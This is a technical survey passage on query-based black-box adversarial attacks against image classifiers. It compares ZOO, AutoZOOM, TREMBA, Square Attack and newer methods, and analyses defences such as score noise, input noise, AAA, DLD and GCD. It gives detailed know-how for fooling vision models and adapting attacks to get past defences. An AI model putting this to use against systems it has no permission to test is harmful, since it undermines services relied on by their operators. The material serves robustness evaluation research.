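Step size may explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. Both attacks began with the same Adam step of 0.002 per latent coordinate, but how far that moves the image depends on the decoder. If the decoder amplifies its input, the attack takes larger steps, succeeds sooner and leaves more distortion. Consistent with this, the learned decoder's distortion was 27% higher. But step size probably doesn't explain all of the learned decoder's advantage. With a starting constant of 1, the attack using it came within the CIFAR-10 limit after 346 queries on average, compared with 1,006 for the bilinear decoder.

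The ImageNet gap of 704 queries is weak evidence because it comes from only 50 images. In such attacks, query counts often vary between images by about as much as their mean. If they do here, each mean is uncertain by about 2,000 queries.

The choice of images also favoured the learned decoder. All 50 images came from ten randomly chosen classes, which also supplied the target labels, and the autoencoder trained on about 9,000 images from the same ten classes. Any benefit from knowing what the target class looks like should therefore have appeared here. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder trained on 9,900 of the 10,000 test images, and the attacks used the remaining 100. For MNIST, it trained on 50,000 digits from a separate, enlarged collection. None of these tests measures how the decoder performs on unfamiliar kinds of images.

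With ZOO's coordinate-wise estimator, switching from the bilinear to the learned decoder made a larger difference on ImageNet, raising the success rate from 76% to 92% and cutting the mean number of queries to the first success by 29%. But the distortion at first success was about four times as high, so the attack may again have been taking longer steps with the learned decoder.

Reducing the size of the search space matters far more than the choice of decoder. When Tu and colleagues ran AutoZOOM on ImageNet at full image size, it did not succeed within 200,000 queries. That result may exaggerate the benefit of a smaller space, because their rule for the probe step gives a value too small for 32-bit arithmetic at full size. They concede that the learned decoder's gain over the bilinear one can be marginal, and they recommend the bilinear version for testing robustness because it is easy to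 set up and needs no training.

### Fitting the decoder to gradients

An attacker who wants to capture more of the gradient can fit the decoder to gradients instead of photographs. Suppose that the attacker has $K$ example gradients $g_k$, each scaled to length 1, and wants the $m$ perpendicular directions that capture as much of them as possible. With those directions as the columns of a matrix $W$, the problem is

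$$\max_{W^{\top}W = I} \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \|W^{\top} g_k\|_2^2$$

The sum is the average share $\rho$ of the gradient's squared length that lies in the search space, which determines progress per query when there are few directions. Principal component analysis solves this problem exactly if it skips the usual step of subtracting the mean. A linear autoencoder solves essentially the same problem for whatever data it receives, so switching from photographs to gradients changes only the training data.

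A score-based attacker must compute the gradients on other models, so the resulting directions help only if the target's gradients lie in roughly the same subspace.

Li and colleagues tried this in one version of QEBA, their label-only attack. They averaged the gradients of five ImageNet networks on each image and kept the 9,408 leading components, one-sixteenth of the image's dimensions. They report using 280,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, although that set has only 50,000. They then attacked a sixth network, ResNet-18, on 50 pairs of images and compared the result with two fixed decoders of the same size. The table gives success rates for two limits on the mean squared change per coordinate.

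| Search space | 5,000 queries, limit 0.001 | 10,000 queries, limit 0.001 | 10,000 queries, limit 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 16% | 50% | 6% |
| Bilinear | 40% | 74% | 32% |
| Low frequencies | 42% | 76% | 30% |
| Components of gradients | 36% | 74% | 20% |

Searching over the gradient components worked far better than searching over the full image, but no better than plain resizing. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 examples are too few to find the best directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Fitted directions might also have a larger advantage in a much smaller search space, because 9,408 dimensions are enough for smooth patterns to capture a good part of the gradient. Storing the fitted directions takes 5.7 gigabytes, since the matrix holds 1.4 billion numbers at 32 bits each.

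Much of the same team then replaced the matrix with non-linear decoders. In *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) prove bounds for linear and non-linear projections and give conditions under which one is better than the other. Their attack, NonLinear-BA, comes in three versions, based on an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the latent vector, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce examples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that when the gradient patterns are complex, the GAN version stops reducing the distortion after relatively few queries and settles on a poor solution. A low upper limit on $\rho$ would have this effect.

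The best size for a learned search space may carry over from one model to another. *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PSBA, reports that the optimal scale was fairly stable across models and datasets. A tester could therefore look for the best scale on a model whose weights are available.

### Training the decoder to fool another model

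A more direct approach skips the gradients and trains the decoder to produce perturbations that work. Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-Based Embedding*, call their version TREMBA. The encoder receives the photograph $x$ and returns a latent vector $z = E(x)$, and the decoder turns it into a perturbation

$$\delta = \epsilon \tanh(D(z))$$

which changes no coordinate by more than $\epsilon$. Training minimises Carlini and Wagner's hinge loss on *source models* whose weights the attacker has. The margin $\kappa$ is 200, a high value that helps the perturbations to fool other models too. The attacker then searches the latent space with natural evolution strategies, using 20 samples per estimate. TREMBA keeps its encoder, since $E(x)$ supplies the starting point.

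On ImageNet they trained against four source networks using 49,000 images and tested on another 1,000, with $\epsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 pixel scale. The table shows the success rate and the mean number of queries. None of the source networks is closely related to DenseNet-121. The defended network is a ResNeXt-101 with adversarial training and denoising layers, and its source was a similarly defended ResNet-152. The targeted attacks try to make the classifier output "tench", a fish.

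| Attack | DenseNet-121, untargeted | DenseNet-121, targeted | Defended network, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution strategies, full image | 100%; 1,235 | 95.7%; 12,538 | 29.7%; 26,526 |
| The same, started from a source-model perturbation | 100%; 838 | 96.6%; 8,627 | 32.8%; 20,446 |
| AutoZOOM's autoencoder | 94.6%; 4,567 | 32.0%; 37,628 | 38.8%; 14,605 |
| TREMBA | 100%; 172 | 98.5%; 1,124 | 49.6%; 5,985 |

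Failures greatly increase these means. When an attack succeeded less often than the best one, Huang and Zhang counted each additional failure as 50,000 queries, the maximum allowed.

TREMBA needed about an eighth as many queries as the attack in the second row to make DenseNet-121 predict a chosen class. Both attacks use the source models to get a starting point, so the gap suggests that the learned search space itself helps, though TREMBA's starting point may also be better. The search hardly matters in some easy attacks. TREMBA succeeded on nine of ten images sent to Google's Cloud Vision service, with a mean of eight queries. A single gradient estimate takes 20 queries, so the starting perturbation alone must have been enough for most of those images.

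On the undefended network, AutoZOOM's autoencoder did worse than a search of the full image, even when failed attacks were left out of the average. Its successful untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121 took about 1,950 queries on average, compared with 1,235 for the full-image search. Shrinking the latent space to 512 dimensions lowered the untargeted success rate to between 64% and 72% on the four networks tested. TREMBA's advantage therefore cannot come from a small search space alone. The test did not include AutoZOOM's bilinear version, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder itself or the smoothness of its patterns caused the poor results. On the defended network, where other tests also favoured smooth perturbations, the autoencoder did better than the full-image search.

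TREMBA's query counts do not include the preparation the attack requires. The attacker needs labelled images and the weights of suitable source models, and must train a generator for 500 epochs. Targeted attacks need a separate generator for each target class. The source models must respond to features similar to those the target model uses, but their architectures can differ. With "tench" as the target class, attacks on DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2 took 30% to 40% more queries than attacks on VGG-19. The source models included VGG-16, which is closely related to VGG-19, but none closely related to the other two.

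A poorly matched source model can lower an attack's success rate. The method of Cheng and colleagues, which guides its random directions with the source model's gradient, succeeded in only 40% of attempts on an MNIST network whose architecture differed from the source's. Natural evolution strategies succeeded in 90% without a source model, and TREMBA succeeded in 93%. An attack that uses a learned search space may therefore be less sensitive to a mismatch than one guided by the source model's gradient.

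### Decoders in recent attacks

Learned decoders are still used, for example by Khine and colleagues, who report that their label-only attack reduced the size of targeted perturbations on ResNet-50 by a factor of six compared with earlier methods. This figure is for the whole attack, which also follows the curvature of the decision boundary. A single autoencoder trained on ImageNet also worked for photographs of places and faces, so the decoder does not need to be trained on images from the attacked classes.

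They attribute part of the gain to a larger search space, arguing that differences between decoder outputs can span up to $2k$ dimensions when the latent vector has $k$. Their theorem covers differences between any two outputs, but $D(z_s)$ is fixed in an attack on one photograph. The available perturbations are therefore a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs and still have at most $k$ dimensions.

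Other recent attacks do not use a learned decoder. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, search a 32×32×3 grid and scale it up. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based ImageNet classifier, their score-based attack lowered the median number of queries by 22.5% compared with the best existing attack they tested.

A tester who already has a learned decoder can compare it with bilinear enlargement by running the slope test from the previous section on the target, taking small random steps from the current latent vector. Fifty directions per decoder are enough to detect a twofold advantage but not a 5% advantage.

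## Query costs on ImageNet

On average, AutoZOOM needs about 1,700 queries to make Inception-v3 misclassify an ImageNet photograph and about 14,000 to make it predict a chosen class. ZOO needs about 270,000 and 2.2 million queries for the same two tasks. Both attacks searched spaces of the same size in these tests, so a smaller search space cannot explain the gap. Much of the gap may come from how much each attack changes the image per query.

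### ZOO and AutoZOOM on Inception-v3

Chen and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet photographs, leaving out small images and those that Inception-v3 already misclassified. Each attack searched the 32×32×3 grid with the constant fixed at 10 and ran for at most 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes. They point out that 1,500 iterations produce only 192,000 slope estimates, fewer than the number of coordinates in the image. But each estimate takes two queries, so the limit was 384,000 queries per image.

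ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with a mean L2 distortion of 1.20, while the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 0.37. The grid probably accounts for part of this threefold difference in distortion. When Guo and colleagues restricted a white-box attack to a similar share of an image's dimensions, its distortion rose by a factor of 1.6 even with exact gradients. Inexact gradient estimates and the early stop would then account for the remaining factor of about two.

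Tu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same 50 photographs and reported how many queries a successful attack took, which Chen and colleagues had not. Every attack searched 3,072 coordinates, with a starting constant of 10 and an initial Adam step of 0.002. The last column gives the distortion per pixel at first success, in millionths.

| Goal | Attack | Estimator and decoder | Success rate | Mean queries, first success | Distortion |
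|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | ZOO | Coordinate-wise, bilinear | 94% | 271,628 | 23.2 |
| Untargeted | AutoZOOM | Random-direction, bilinear | 100% | 1,695 | 30.2 |
| Targeted | ZOO | Coordinate-wise, bilinear | 76% | 2,226,405 | 42.5 |
| Targeted | ZOO | Coordinate-wise, learned | 92% | 1,588,920 | 172 |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM | Random-direction, bilinear | 100% | 14,229 | 126 |
| Targeted | AutoZOOM | Random-direction, learned | 100% | 13,525 | 136 |

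ZOO failed on 12 of the 50 targeted attacks with bilinear resizing, although its limit of 20,000 iterations allowed 5.12 million queries. AutoZOOM never failed, although it was allowed only about 200,000 queries to reach a first success.

### What the smaller search space explains

Tu and colleagues also ran AutoZOOM without a decoder, so it searched every coordinate of the image. This version did not succeed on ImageNet within 200,000 queries, and they estimated that searching the smaller space reduced the number of queries by at least 95%. The reduction was only 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. If the number of queries had grown in proportion to the number of coordinates, the reduction would have been 75% on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10.

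The ImageNet figure probably overestimates the benefit of reducing the search space, because AutoZOOM's probe step is too small for 32-bit arithmetic at full image size. Repeating the full-size attack with a step proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ would show how much of the failure was due to the size of the search space.

The smaller search space does not explain why AutoZOOM needs fewer queries than ZOO, because ZOO also used one. Tu and colleagues attribute the difference to AutoZOOM's random-direction estimator. But a random direction is on average no better aligned with the gradient than a random coordinate, so the estimator must help in some other way.

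### Step length

One candidate explanation is the way Adam turns the estimates into steps. The following calculation is inferred from the published settings, and neither paper tests it. It assumes that the loss is locally linear and that its gradient $g$ over the $m$ search coordinates changes slowly.

In ZOO, after a few similar slope estimates at a coordinate, Adam moves that coordinate by about the step size $\eta$ against the slope $g_i$. Each such update takes two queries and lowers the loss by $\eta|g_i|$, so the average decrease per two queries is $\eta$ times the mean absolute slope.

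In AutoZOOM, two queries give an estimate for every coordinate. With the scaling factor $b = 1$, the entry for coordinate $i$ averages $g_i/m$. Its typical size is about $\|g\|/m$, because the slopes of all the other coordinates add noise. Adam divides the average by the typical size, so coordinate $i$ drifts against its slope by about $\eta g_i/\|g\|$ per update. Every coordinate drifts at once, and the loss falls by

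$$\eta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{g_i^2}{\|g\|} = \eta\,\|g\|$$

If all the slopes have the same size, $\|g\|$ is $\sqrt{m}$ times that size. AutoZOOM then gains $\sqrt{m}$ times as much per query as ZOO, or about 55 times as much in a space of 3,072 coordinates. But the noise also moves every coordinate and adds distortion.

AutoZOOM's measured advantage over ZOO was larger. The table gives the ratio of ZOO's queries to AutoZOOM's and converts both counts to Adam updates, assuming 256 queries per update for ZOO and two for AutoZOOM.

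| Test | Query ratio | ZOO, updates | AutoZOOM, updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, bilinear | 156 | 8,697 | 7,114 |
| Targeted, learned | 117 | 6,207 | 6,763 |
| Untargeted, bilinear | 160 | 1,061 | 848 |

Uneven slopes could account for the difference. They lower the mean absolute slope relative to $\|g\|$, so ZOO uses more of its queries on coordinates with little or no slope. With normally distributed slopes, the predicted ratio rises to 69. If an eighth of the coordinates had equal slopes and the rest had none, the ratio would be 157.

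The calculation only partly matches the results on the small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their search spaces have 196 and 192 coordinates, so it predicts that ZOO needs about 14 times as many queries as AutoZOOM. In targeted attacks with bilinear resizing, ZOO needed between 12 and 22 times as many. In untargeted attacks, it needed 80 times as many on MNIST and 46 times as many on CIFAR-10, which the calculation does not explain.

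The schedule for increasing the constant could instead explain the ImageNet results. By the calculation, one ZOO update should lower the loss more than twice as much as one AutoZOOM update, yet the two attacks needed similar numbers of updates. Both multiplied the constant by 10 after every 1,000 updates without a success. Each increase suddenly enlarges the gradients, and Adam takes longer steps until its average of squared gradients catches up. If these jumps largely determine when an attack succeeds, both attacks will need a similar number of updates, and the query ratio will be close to 128.

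Retuning ZOO's step size would test the step-length explanation, but Tu and colleagues do not report trying other step sizes. A fair test would run each attack with several step sizes, raise the constant after a fixed number of queries instead of updates, and compare the best settings at the same distortion. If step length is the main cause, longer steps should remove much of ZOO's disadvantage, but maybe not all of it, because matching AutoZOOM would take steps of about 0.11 per coordinate and the loss may not be close to linear over that distance.

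### Failures and query limits

A mean query count over successful attacks leaves out the images that need the most queries. If each of ZOO's failed targeted attacks counts as 5.12 million queries, its mean rises from 2.23 million to 2.92 million, and the ratio to AutoZOOM's mean rises from 156 to 205. A mean over successes can also fall when an attack gets worse, because it excludes the hard images on which the attack now fails. *BlackboxBench* shows that some images are hard for every attack it tested, and that they tend to lie far from the model's decision boundary. A fair comparison uses the images on which both attacks succeeded, or plots the success rate against the number of queries.

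What counts as a failure also depends on the query limit. ZOO's average successful targeted attack would have failed under the limit of 384,000 queries that Chen and colleagues used for untargeted attacks. Many recent tests stop at 10,000 queries, which would let ZOO complete only 39 iterations on the 32×32×3 grid and draw each coordinate less than twice on average. Its success rate would be close to zero, but that would not be a measure of the classifier's robustness.

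### First success or a fixed distortion

An attack that takes long, noisy steps can succeed early with a large perturbation. With bilinear resizing, ZOO's mean distortion at its first success was lower than AutoZOOM's by about two thirds in targeted attacks and by 23% in untargeted ones. Some of this difference may be a selection effect, since ZOO's mean omits the images it failed on. With the learned decoder, ZOO's distortion was higher than AutoZOOM's.

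The gap between ZOO and AutoZOOM narrows when both must reach the same distortion. In the untargeted test, Tu and colleagues also counted queries until the distortion fell to 50 millionths per pixel. AutoZOOM's mean rose from 1,695 to 4,639 and ZOO's from 271,628 to 334,902, so the ratio of ZOO's mean to AutoZOOM's fell from 160 to 72. These means still cover different images, because ZOO met the limit on 43 of the 50 and AutoZOOM on 47. In the targeted test, the limit was 200 millionths, which is higher than the mean distortion of every attack at first success. Reaching it therefore added only 6% to AutoZOOM's query count with bilinear resizing, and the test does not measure how many queries AutoZOOM would need to match ZOO's 42.5 millionths.

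### Converting distortions

Per-pixel figures are hard to compare with other papers because Tu and colleagues do not say whether they divide the L2 length or its square by the number of pixels. The MNIST results suggest that they divide the length. On MNIST, ZOO met a limit of 0.004 per pixel in about 97% of its successful targeted attacks. If that limit were for the squared length, the L2 limit would be 1.77, below the white-box attack's mean of 2.01 on the same kind of network.

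On ImageNet, the conversion also depends on whether a "pixel" means one colour value or all three. With bilinear resizing, AutoZOOM's mean L2 distortion at its first targeted success was about 34 if each colour value counts as a pixel and about 11 if all three count as one. For ZOO, the figures are 11 and 4.

Other tests use an L∞ limit, which caps the change to each coordinate. A common limit is 0.05, which on Inception-v3 allows an L2 distortion of up to 25.9. An attack allowed that much distortion should need far fewer queries than one that has to find a small L2 perturbation.

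### Images, models and losses

The 50 images in Tu and colleagues' test come from only ten classes. BlackboxBench used 1,000 images, one per class, and drew five such sets to check whether the selection affected the results. The mean query counts and success rates hardly changed between sets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. Results varied widely between individual images, however, so chance has a much larger effect on averages over 50 images. A set of that size is enough to establish a hundredfold difference between two attacks, but not a difference of a few per cent.

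Results also depend on the target model. For most attacks in BlackboxBench, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were easier targets than newer architectures such as ViT-B/16, while Inception-v3 was sometimes as hard as the newer models. *Back in Black* lists three attacks with success rates of at least 99% under an L∞ limit of 0.05, but the published tests used ResNet-50 for Square Attack and ResNet-34 for the other two. The paper could not rank another attack, ZO-ADMM, because it was tested with far fewer restrictions on the attacker.

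Even the choice of loss can change the number of queries severalfold. When the attack by Krone and colleagues used raw scores instead of log scores, its mean query count on a CIFAR-10 network rose from 107 to 579.

### Queries or time

Query counts are the right measure when a service charges for each image. *SoK* (2023), a review of pitfalls in evaluating black-box attacks, recommends comparing attacks by running time instead. It also criticises earlier surveys for drawing conclusions from results obtained in incompatible settings.

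ZOO compares better with AutoZOOM on time than on query counts because it sends 256 probes together. Chen and colleagues' 20-minute runs work out at about 0.8 seconds per batch, or 3 milliseconds per query, whereas they put a single evaluation at tens of milliseconds. An average successful targeted attack would take ZOO about 1.9 hours at 3 milliseconds per query, and AutoZOOM about five minutes at 20 milliseconds per query. ZOO would then take about 24 times as long, although it uses 156 times as many queries. If a service answered 256 queries as quickly as two, the attacks would take about the same time.

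Newer attacks can also save time by using more queries. On CIFAR-10, Krone and colleagues' attack normally sends one query per round and needs 107 rounds. With eight queries per round, it needs 24 rounds and about 190 queries in total. With 64 per round, it needs 13 rounds and about 830 queries.

### Costs in 2026

Krone and colleagues give recent figures for untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 correctly classified images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Their own attack, RIBA, trains a small network on the results of past queries to predict which perturbations will work, so it can improve its guesses between queries. SimBA is a random-search attack, like Square Attack, and adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time. In the last column, each failure counts as 10,000 queries.

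| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Median queries | Mean queries with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | 2,849 |
| Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | 260 |
| RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 317 |

Square Attack's mean query count is seven times its median, so a small number of hard images account for most of its queries. RIBA needs fewer queries on such images, averaging 2,069 on the hardest 5%, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack.

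AutoZOOM's mean of 1,695 queries for an untargeted attack is not directly comparable with these lower figures, because the tasks differ. The attacks in the table stop as soon as they find an adversarial example within a generous distortion limit, whereas AutoZOOM minimises L2 distortion from the start. If a tester only wants to know whether such an example exists, Square Attack will probably need fewer queries.

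BlackboxBench has the broadest comparison of score-based attacks. On ResNet-50, the strongest attacks were MCG and PRGF, which use a surrogate model's gradients to guide the search. They outperformed Square Attack, the best random-search method, which needs no surrogate. SignHunter was the best of the attacks that estimate gradients from queries alone. Before 2022, most new methods improved either the success rate or the number of queries, but not both. The attacks that have since improved both combine queries with surrogate models.

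Researchers still develop attacks that estimate gradients without a surrogate. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (Xu, 2026) introduces GS-PowerHP, which searches all 150,528 coordinates of a 224×224 image. In each update, it queries ten noisy copies of the current image and moves towards the copies with the best scores. The noise starts at about 0.05 per coordinate, 500 times ZOO's probe step, and shrinks during the attack.

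Xu tested attacks on the hard task of making ResNet-50 predict the class it had scored least likely for each of 100 images. GS-PowerHP succeeded on 78% of them within 3,000 updates, or about 30,000 queries, with a mean L2 distortion of about 18 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. ZO-SGD, which probes random directions, succeeded on 80% but with five times the distortion. Shrinking the noise seems to help GS-PowerHP. In a separate test using the same settings for both versions, it succeeded on 80% of images, compared with 61% when the noise was held constant.

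On average, GS-PowerHP took 1,389 updates, or about 14,000 queries, to find its smallest successful perturbation. AutoZOOM's count for targeted attacks is about the same, but it measures queries to the first success, on another network and with easier target classes. GS-PowerHP did not reduce its search space and used raw probabilities in its loss, so the log loss and a bilinear grid might considerably reduce the number of queries it needs.

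Square Attack succeeded on all 100 images with a mean of 2,209 queries, but its L2 distortion was about 25. Under the much tighter L2 limit in Reza and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in about a third of targeted attempts.

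## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

More queries can make a slow attack succeed, but they don't help if its finite differences carry no information about the gradient. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make the differences inaccurate, and if the search space is too small, the attack can fail even with accurate slopes. Other common causes of failure are noise, scores altered by a defence, pixels stored at low precision, and scores that don't change with small changes to the input.

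### Noise in the scores

Suppose that each loss value contains independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two such values has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and dividing by $2h$ gives the error of a central difference:

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

With $\sigma = 0.001$ and ZOO's step of 0.0001, the noise in each slope estimate is about 7. A typical pixel slope on the bagel photograph was about 0.07, so the sign of each estimate would be close to random. The tester can detect the noise by submitting the same image about 20 times and comparing the scores.

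Averaging $k$ repeats of each probe divides the error by $\sqrt{k}$. Reducing it from 7 to 0.07 takes about 10,000 repeats, or 20,000 queries per coordinate. Making $h$ a hundred times larger has the same effect without extra queries, as long as the loss is nearly linear over a step of 0.01.

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) defended classifiers by adding Gaussian noise to the returned probabilities. A variance below 0.000001 was enough to block ZOO, and test accuracy was unchanged even at a variance of 0.0001. ZOO did no better when they averaged 10, 50 or 100 samples and doubled the number of iterations. The same averaging let the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeed, so the noise had not removed the adversarial examples.

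The logarithm in ZOO's loss helps explain why averaging failed. Noise of size 0.001 on a score $p$ changes $\log p$ by about 0.001/$p$. In an untargeted attack on the bagel photograph, the runner-up class had a score of 1.15%, so the log gap would vary by about 0.09. With the constant at 10, the loss would vary by about 0.9. At $h = 0.0001$, the error in each slope would be about 6,000. Averaging 100 samples would lower that to about 600, still thousands of times the true slope.

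Noise can also turn a small score negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. A tester should check how the attack code handles this case, because a run full of undefined losses will fail on any model.

Probes that move every coordinate can tolerate more noise. Khan and colleagues also tested natural evolution strategies (NES), which uses such probes, on 100 ImageNet images. Its success rate fell from 100% to 73% at a noise variance of 0.0001 and to 2% at 0.01.

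### Noise in the image

A defender can add random noise to an image before classifying it. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) tested this with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate. On ImageNet, the mean success rate of six attacks within 20,000 queries fell from 87.9% to 10.0%, while ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same noise made a loss based on raw probabilities vary by 0.04 on average, which causes an error of about 280 in each slope estimate at ZOO's probe step.

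How much this slows an attack depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's probe. Let $\nu$ be the noise per coordinate and $\mu$ the probe step along a Gaussian direction, which is roughly the distance each coordinate moves. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, the probe typically changes it by $\mu\|g\|$. The noise in the two queries changes their difference by about $\sqrt{2}\,\nu\|g\|$. For the same accuracy, the attacker then needs about

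$$1 + 2\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right)^2$$

times as many directions. The factor is 3 when the noise and the probe are equal, and 801 when the noise is 20 times larger.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin et al., 2021) proves an upper bound on the number of queries that also grows with the square of this ratio. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when both $\nu$ and $\mu$ were 0.01. But the attacker cannot enlarge the probe indefinitely. On ImageNet, raising $\mu$ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%, because the loss is not linear over such a distance.

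Input noise distorts coordinate-wise probes much more than random-direction probes, because the noise changes every coordinate while a coordinate-wise probe changes only one. With $\nu = 0.01$, noise would make the loss on the bagel photograph vary by about 0.35, whereas moving a typical pixel by 0.0001 changes the loss by 0.000007. A tester who suspects input noise should therefore probe along random directions.

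A tester has to decide whether to repeat each probe or try new directions. Qin and colleagues tested repeats with $\nu = 0.02$ and small probes, using $\mu = 0.001$ for NES and a setting of 0.1 for Square Attack. The table gives failure rates on ImageNet.

| Repeats per probe | NES, 10,000 queries per repeat | NES, 10,000 queries in total | Square Attack, 10,000 queries in total |
|---|---|---|---|
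| 1 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 35.3% |
| 5 | 70.5% | 77.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 69.1% | 78.1% | 17.1% |

With ten times the query limit, repeats reduced NES's failure rate by only seven percentage points and raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 2,532 to 7,582. When the total number of queries was fixed, repeats made NES slightly worse. This fits the linear calculation, in which a new direction averages out noise as well as a repeat does and also measures a new part of the gradient. Square Attack uses queries only to check whether each change helped, and ten repeats halved its failure rate.

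Changing the probe step matters more for NES. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the step and the number of repeats, NES failed on only 24.5% of images against a ResNet-50 with the same noise. Its successful attacks took about 3,000 queries, three times as many as on the undefended network. A tester who had kept the small step might have concluded that the model was far more robust than it was.

Byun and colleagues also object to averaging because a network is non-linear, so its average output over noisy copies of an image differs from its output on the clean image. They illustrate this with the sum of squared coordinates, for which noise of 0.01 on each of 150,528 coordinates adds about 15 to the average. This offset is the same at every image, so it cancels in a finite difference, and the example does not show that averaging gives a wrong slope. For a real network, however, the offset can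 vary from image to image.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only labels, majority voting over five repeats lowered the success rate from 22.7% to 18.2% with 10,000 queries. With 200,000 queries, voting over 20 repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. A tester with a small query budget could conclude that voting is useless when it only needs more queries.

### Scores that point the wrong way

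Some defences return the same altered scores every time, so repeated queries reveal no noise. One, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), changes the margin between the top two classes. In its linear version, a true margin $L$ between 0 and 6 becomes $6 - L$. As the image gets closer to being misclassified and the true margin falls from 5 to 1, the returned margin rises from 1 to 5. A finite difference therefore gives the correct size of the slope but the wrong sign.

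In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) tested AAA against Square Attack and a version of it that switches between lowering and raising the loss whenever it stops making progress. Their own defence, DLD, breaks the returned margin into short rising and falling pieces with jumps between them. Another version of the attack sometimes accepts a worse image to get past the jumps. The table gives WideResNet-50's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images that it classified correctly before the attack, with 2,500 queries per image.

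| Defence | Standard Square Attack | Most damaging version tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| DLD | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA's linear version looked best under the standard attack but was the worst of the four defences under an adapted one. DLD held up better, but it does not change the predicted label of any image, so every adversarial example for the bare network also fools the network with DLD. Its accuracy of 60.9% therefore measures how hard it is to search with the altered scores, not how robust the classifier is. A tester who owns the model can remove DLD and attack the original scores.

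In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) extend this idea with GCD, a defence that uses the model's own derivatives to choose misleading probabilities. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between the gradient of the returned loss and that of the undefended loss ranged from 25° to 28°. For ten ImageNet images, it ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°.

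An angle of 28° has a squared cosine of 0.78, so by itself it should require only about 30% more queries. Yet on CIFAR-10, GCD cut Square Attack's success rate under an L2 limit from 87.8% to 4.2% within 1,000 queries. The mean number of queries in successful attacks also fell, from 466 to 21, so attacks succeeded almost at once or not at all. This suggests that the failed attacks got stuck in false minima of the returned loss. GCD also preserves the predicted label, so the tester can again check the model without the wrapper.

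### Pixels stored in 8 bits

A service that stores images with 8 bits per colour value can distinguish intensities only in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, about 39 times ZOO's probe step of 0.0001. If the original image has whole 8-bit values, a pixel moved by one probe step in either direction rounds back to its original value. Every finite difference is then exactly zero, so the attack never leaves the original image.

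Suppose instead that the tester's program keeps fractional values and only the service rounds them. A pair of probes 0.0002 apart then falls on opposite sides of a rounding threshold about 5% of the time. When it does, the stored pixel changes by a full level, and dividing by $2h$ makes the estimated slope about 20 times too large. The other 95% of differences are zero, so most queries are wasted, although the estimates are right on average.

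Random directions fare even worse under the rule of Tu and colleagues, who set the step to $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in the image. A unit direction then changes a typical coordinate by

$$\frac{1}{d} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = d^{-3/2}$$

For Inception-v3, a typical pixel changes by about 0.000000007, or less than a five-hundred-thousandth of an 8-bit level. Software that searches a 32×32×3 grid may instead set $d$ to 3,072, the number of grid coordinates. With bilinear enlargement, a typical pixel then changes by about 0.000004, which is still only a thousandth of a level. A tester should check which value of $d$ the AutoZOOM code uses before a run.

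To check whether the service erases the probes, the tester can submit an original and a probed image, then increase the step until their scores differ. A suitable probe moves each coordinate up or down at random by exactly one level, so that rounding does not distort it. On a full Inception-v3 image, its L2 length is about 2.0. Near the start of the bagel attack, such a probe would typically change the loss by about 0.14, if the loss stays close to linear over that distance.

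### Flat scores

When a network is confident, its raw probabilities are nearly flat. The log loss avoids this problem if the smaller scores are available, but not if they round to zero. Chen and colleagues define $\log 0$ as $-\infty$, so the difference between the losses at two probes is undefined when the smaller scores round to zero at both. Code that adds a tiny constant to every score avoids the error but returns the same loss for both probes.

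Rounded scores cause this much sooner. If a service returns four decimal places, the bagel photograph's score for "grand piano", 0.000006, becomes zero, and a targeted attack can't detect small changes in it. The runner-up's score of 0.0115 is still visible, but its smallest possible change moves the loss by about 0.09. To cause that change, a typical pixel would have to move by 0.6 in each direction, which is more than half the intensity range. A step in a random direction can cause the same change with an L2 length of 0.6 each way, which is only about 0.001 per pixel. Some services return only the top few classes, so a target class outside them gives no signal.

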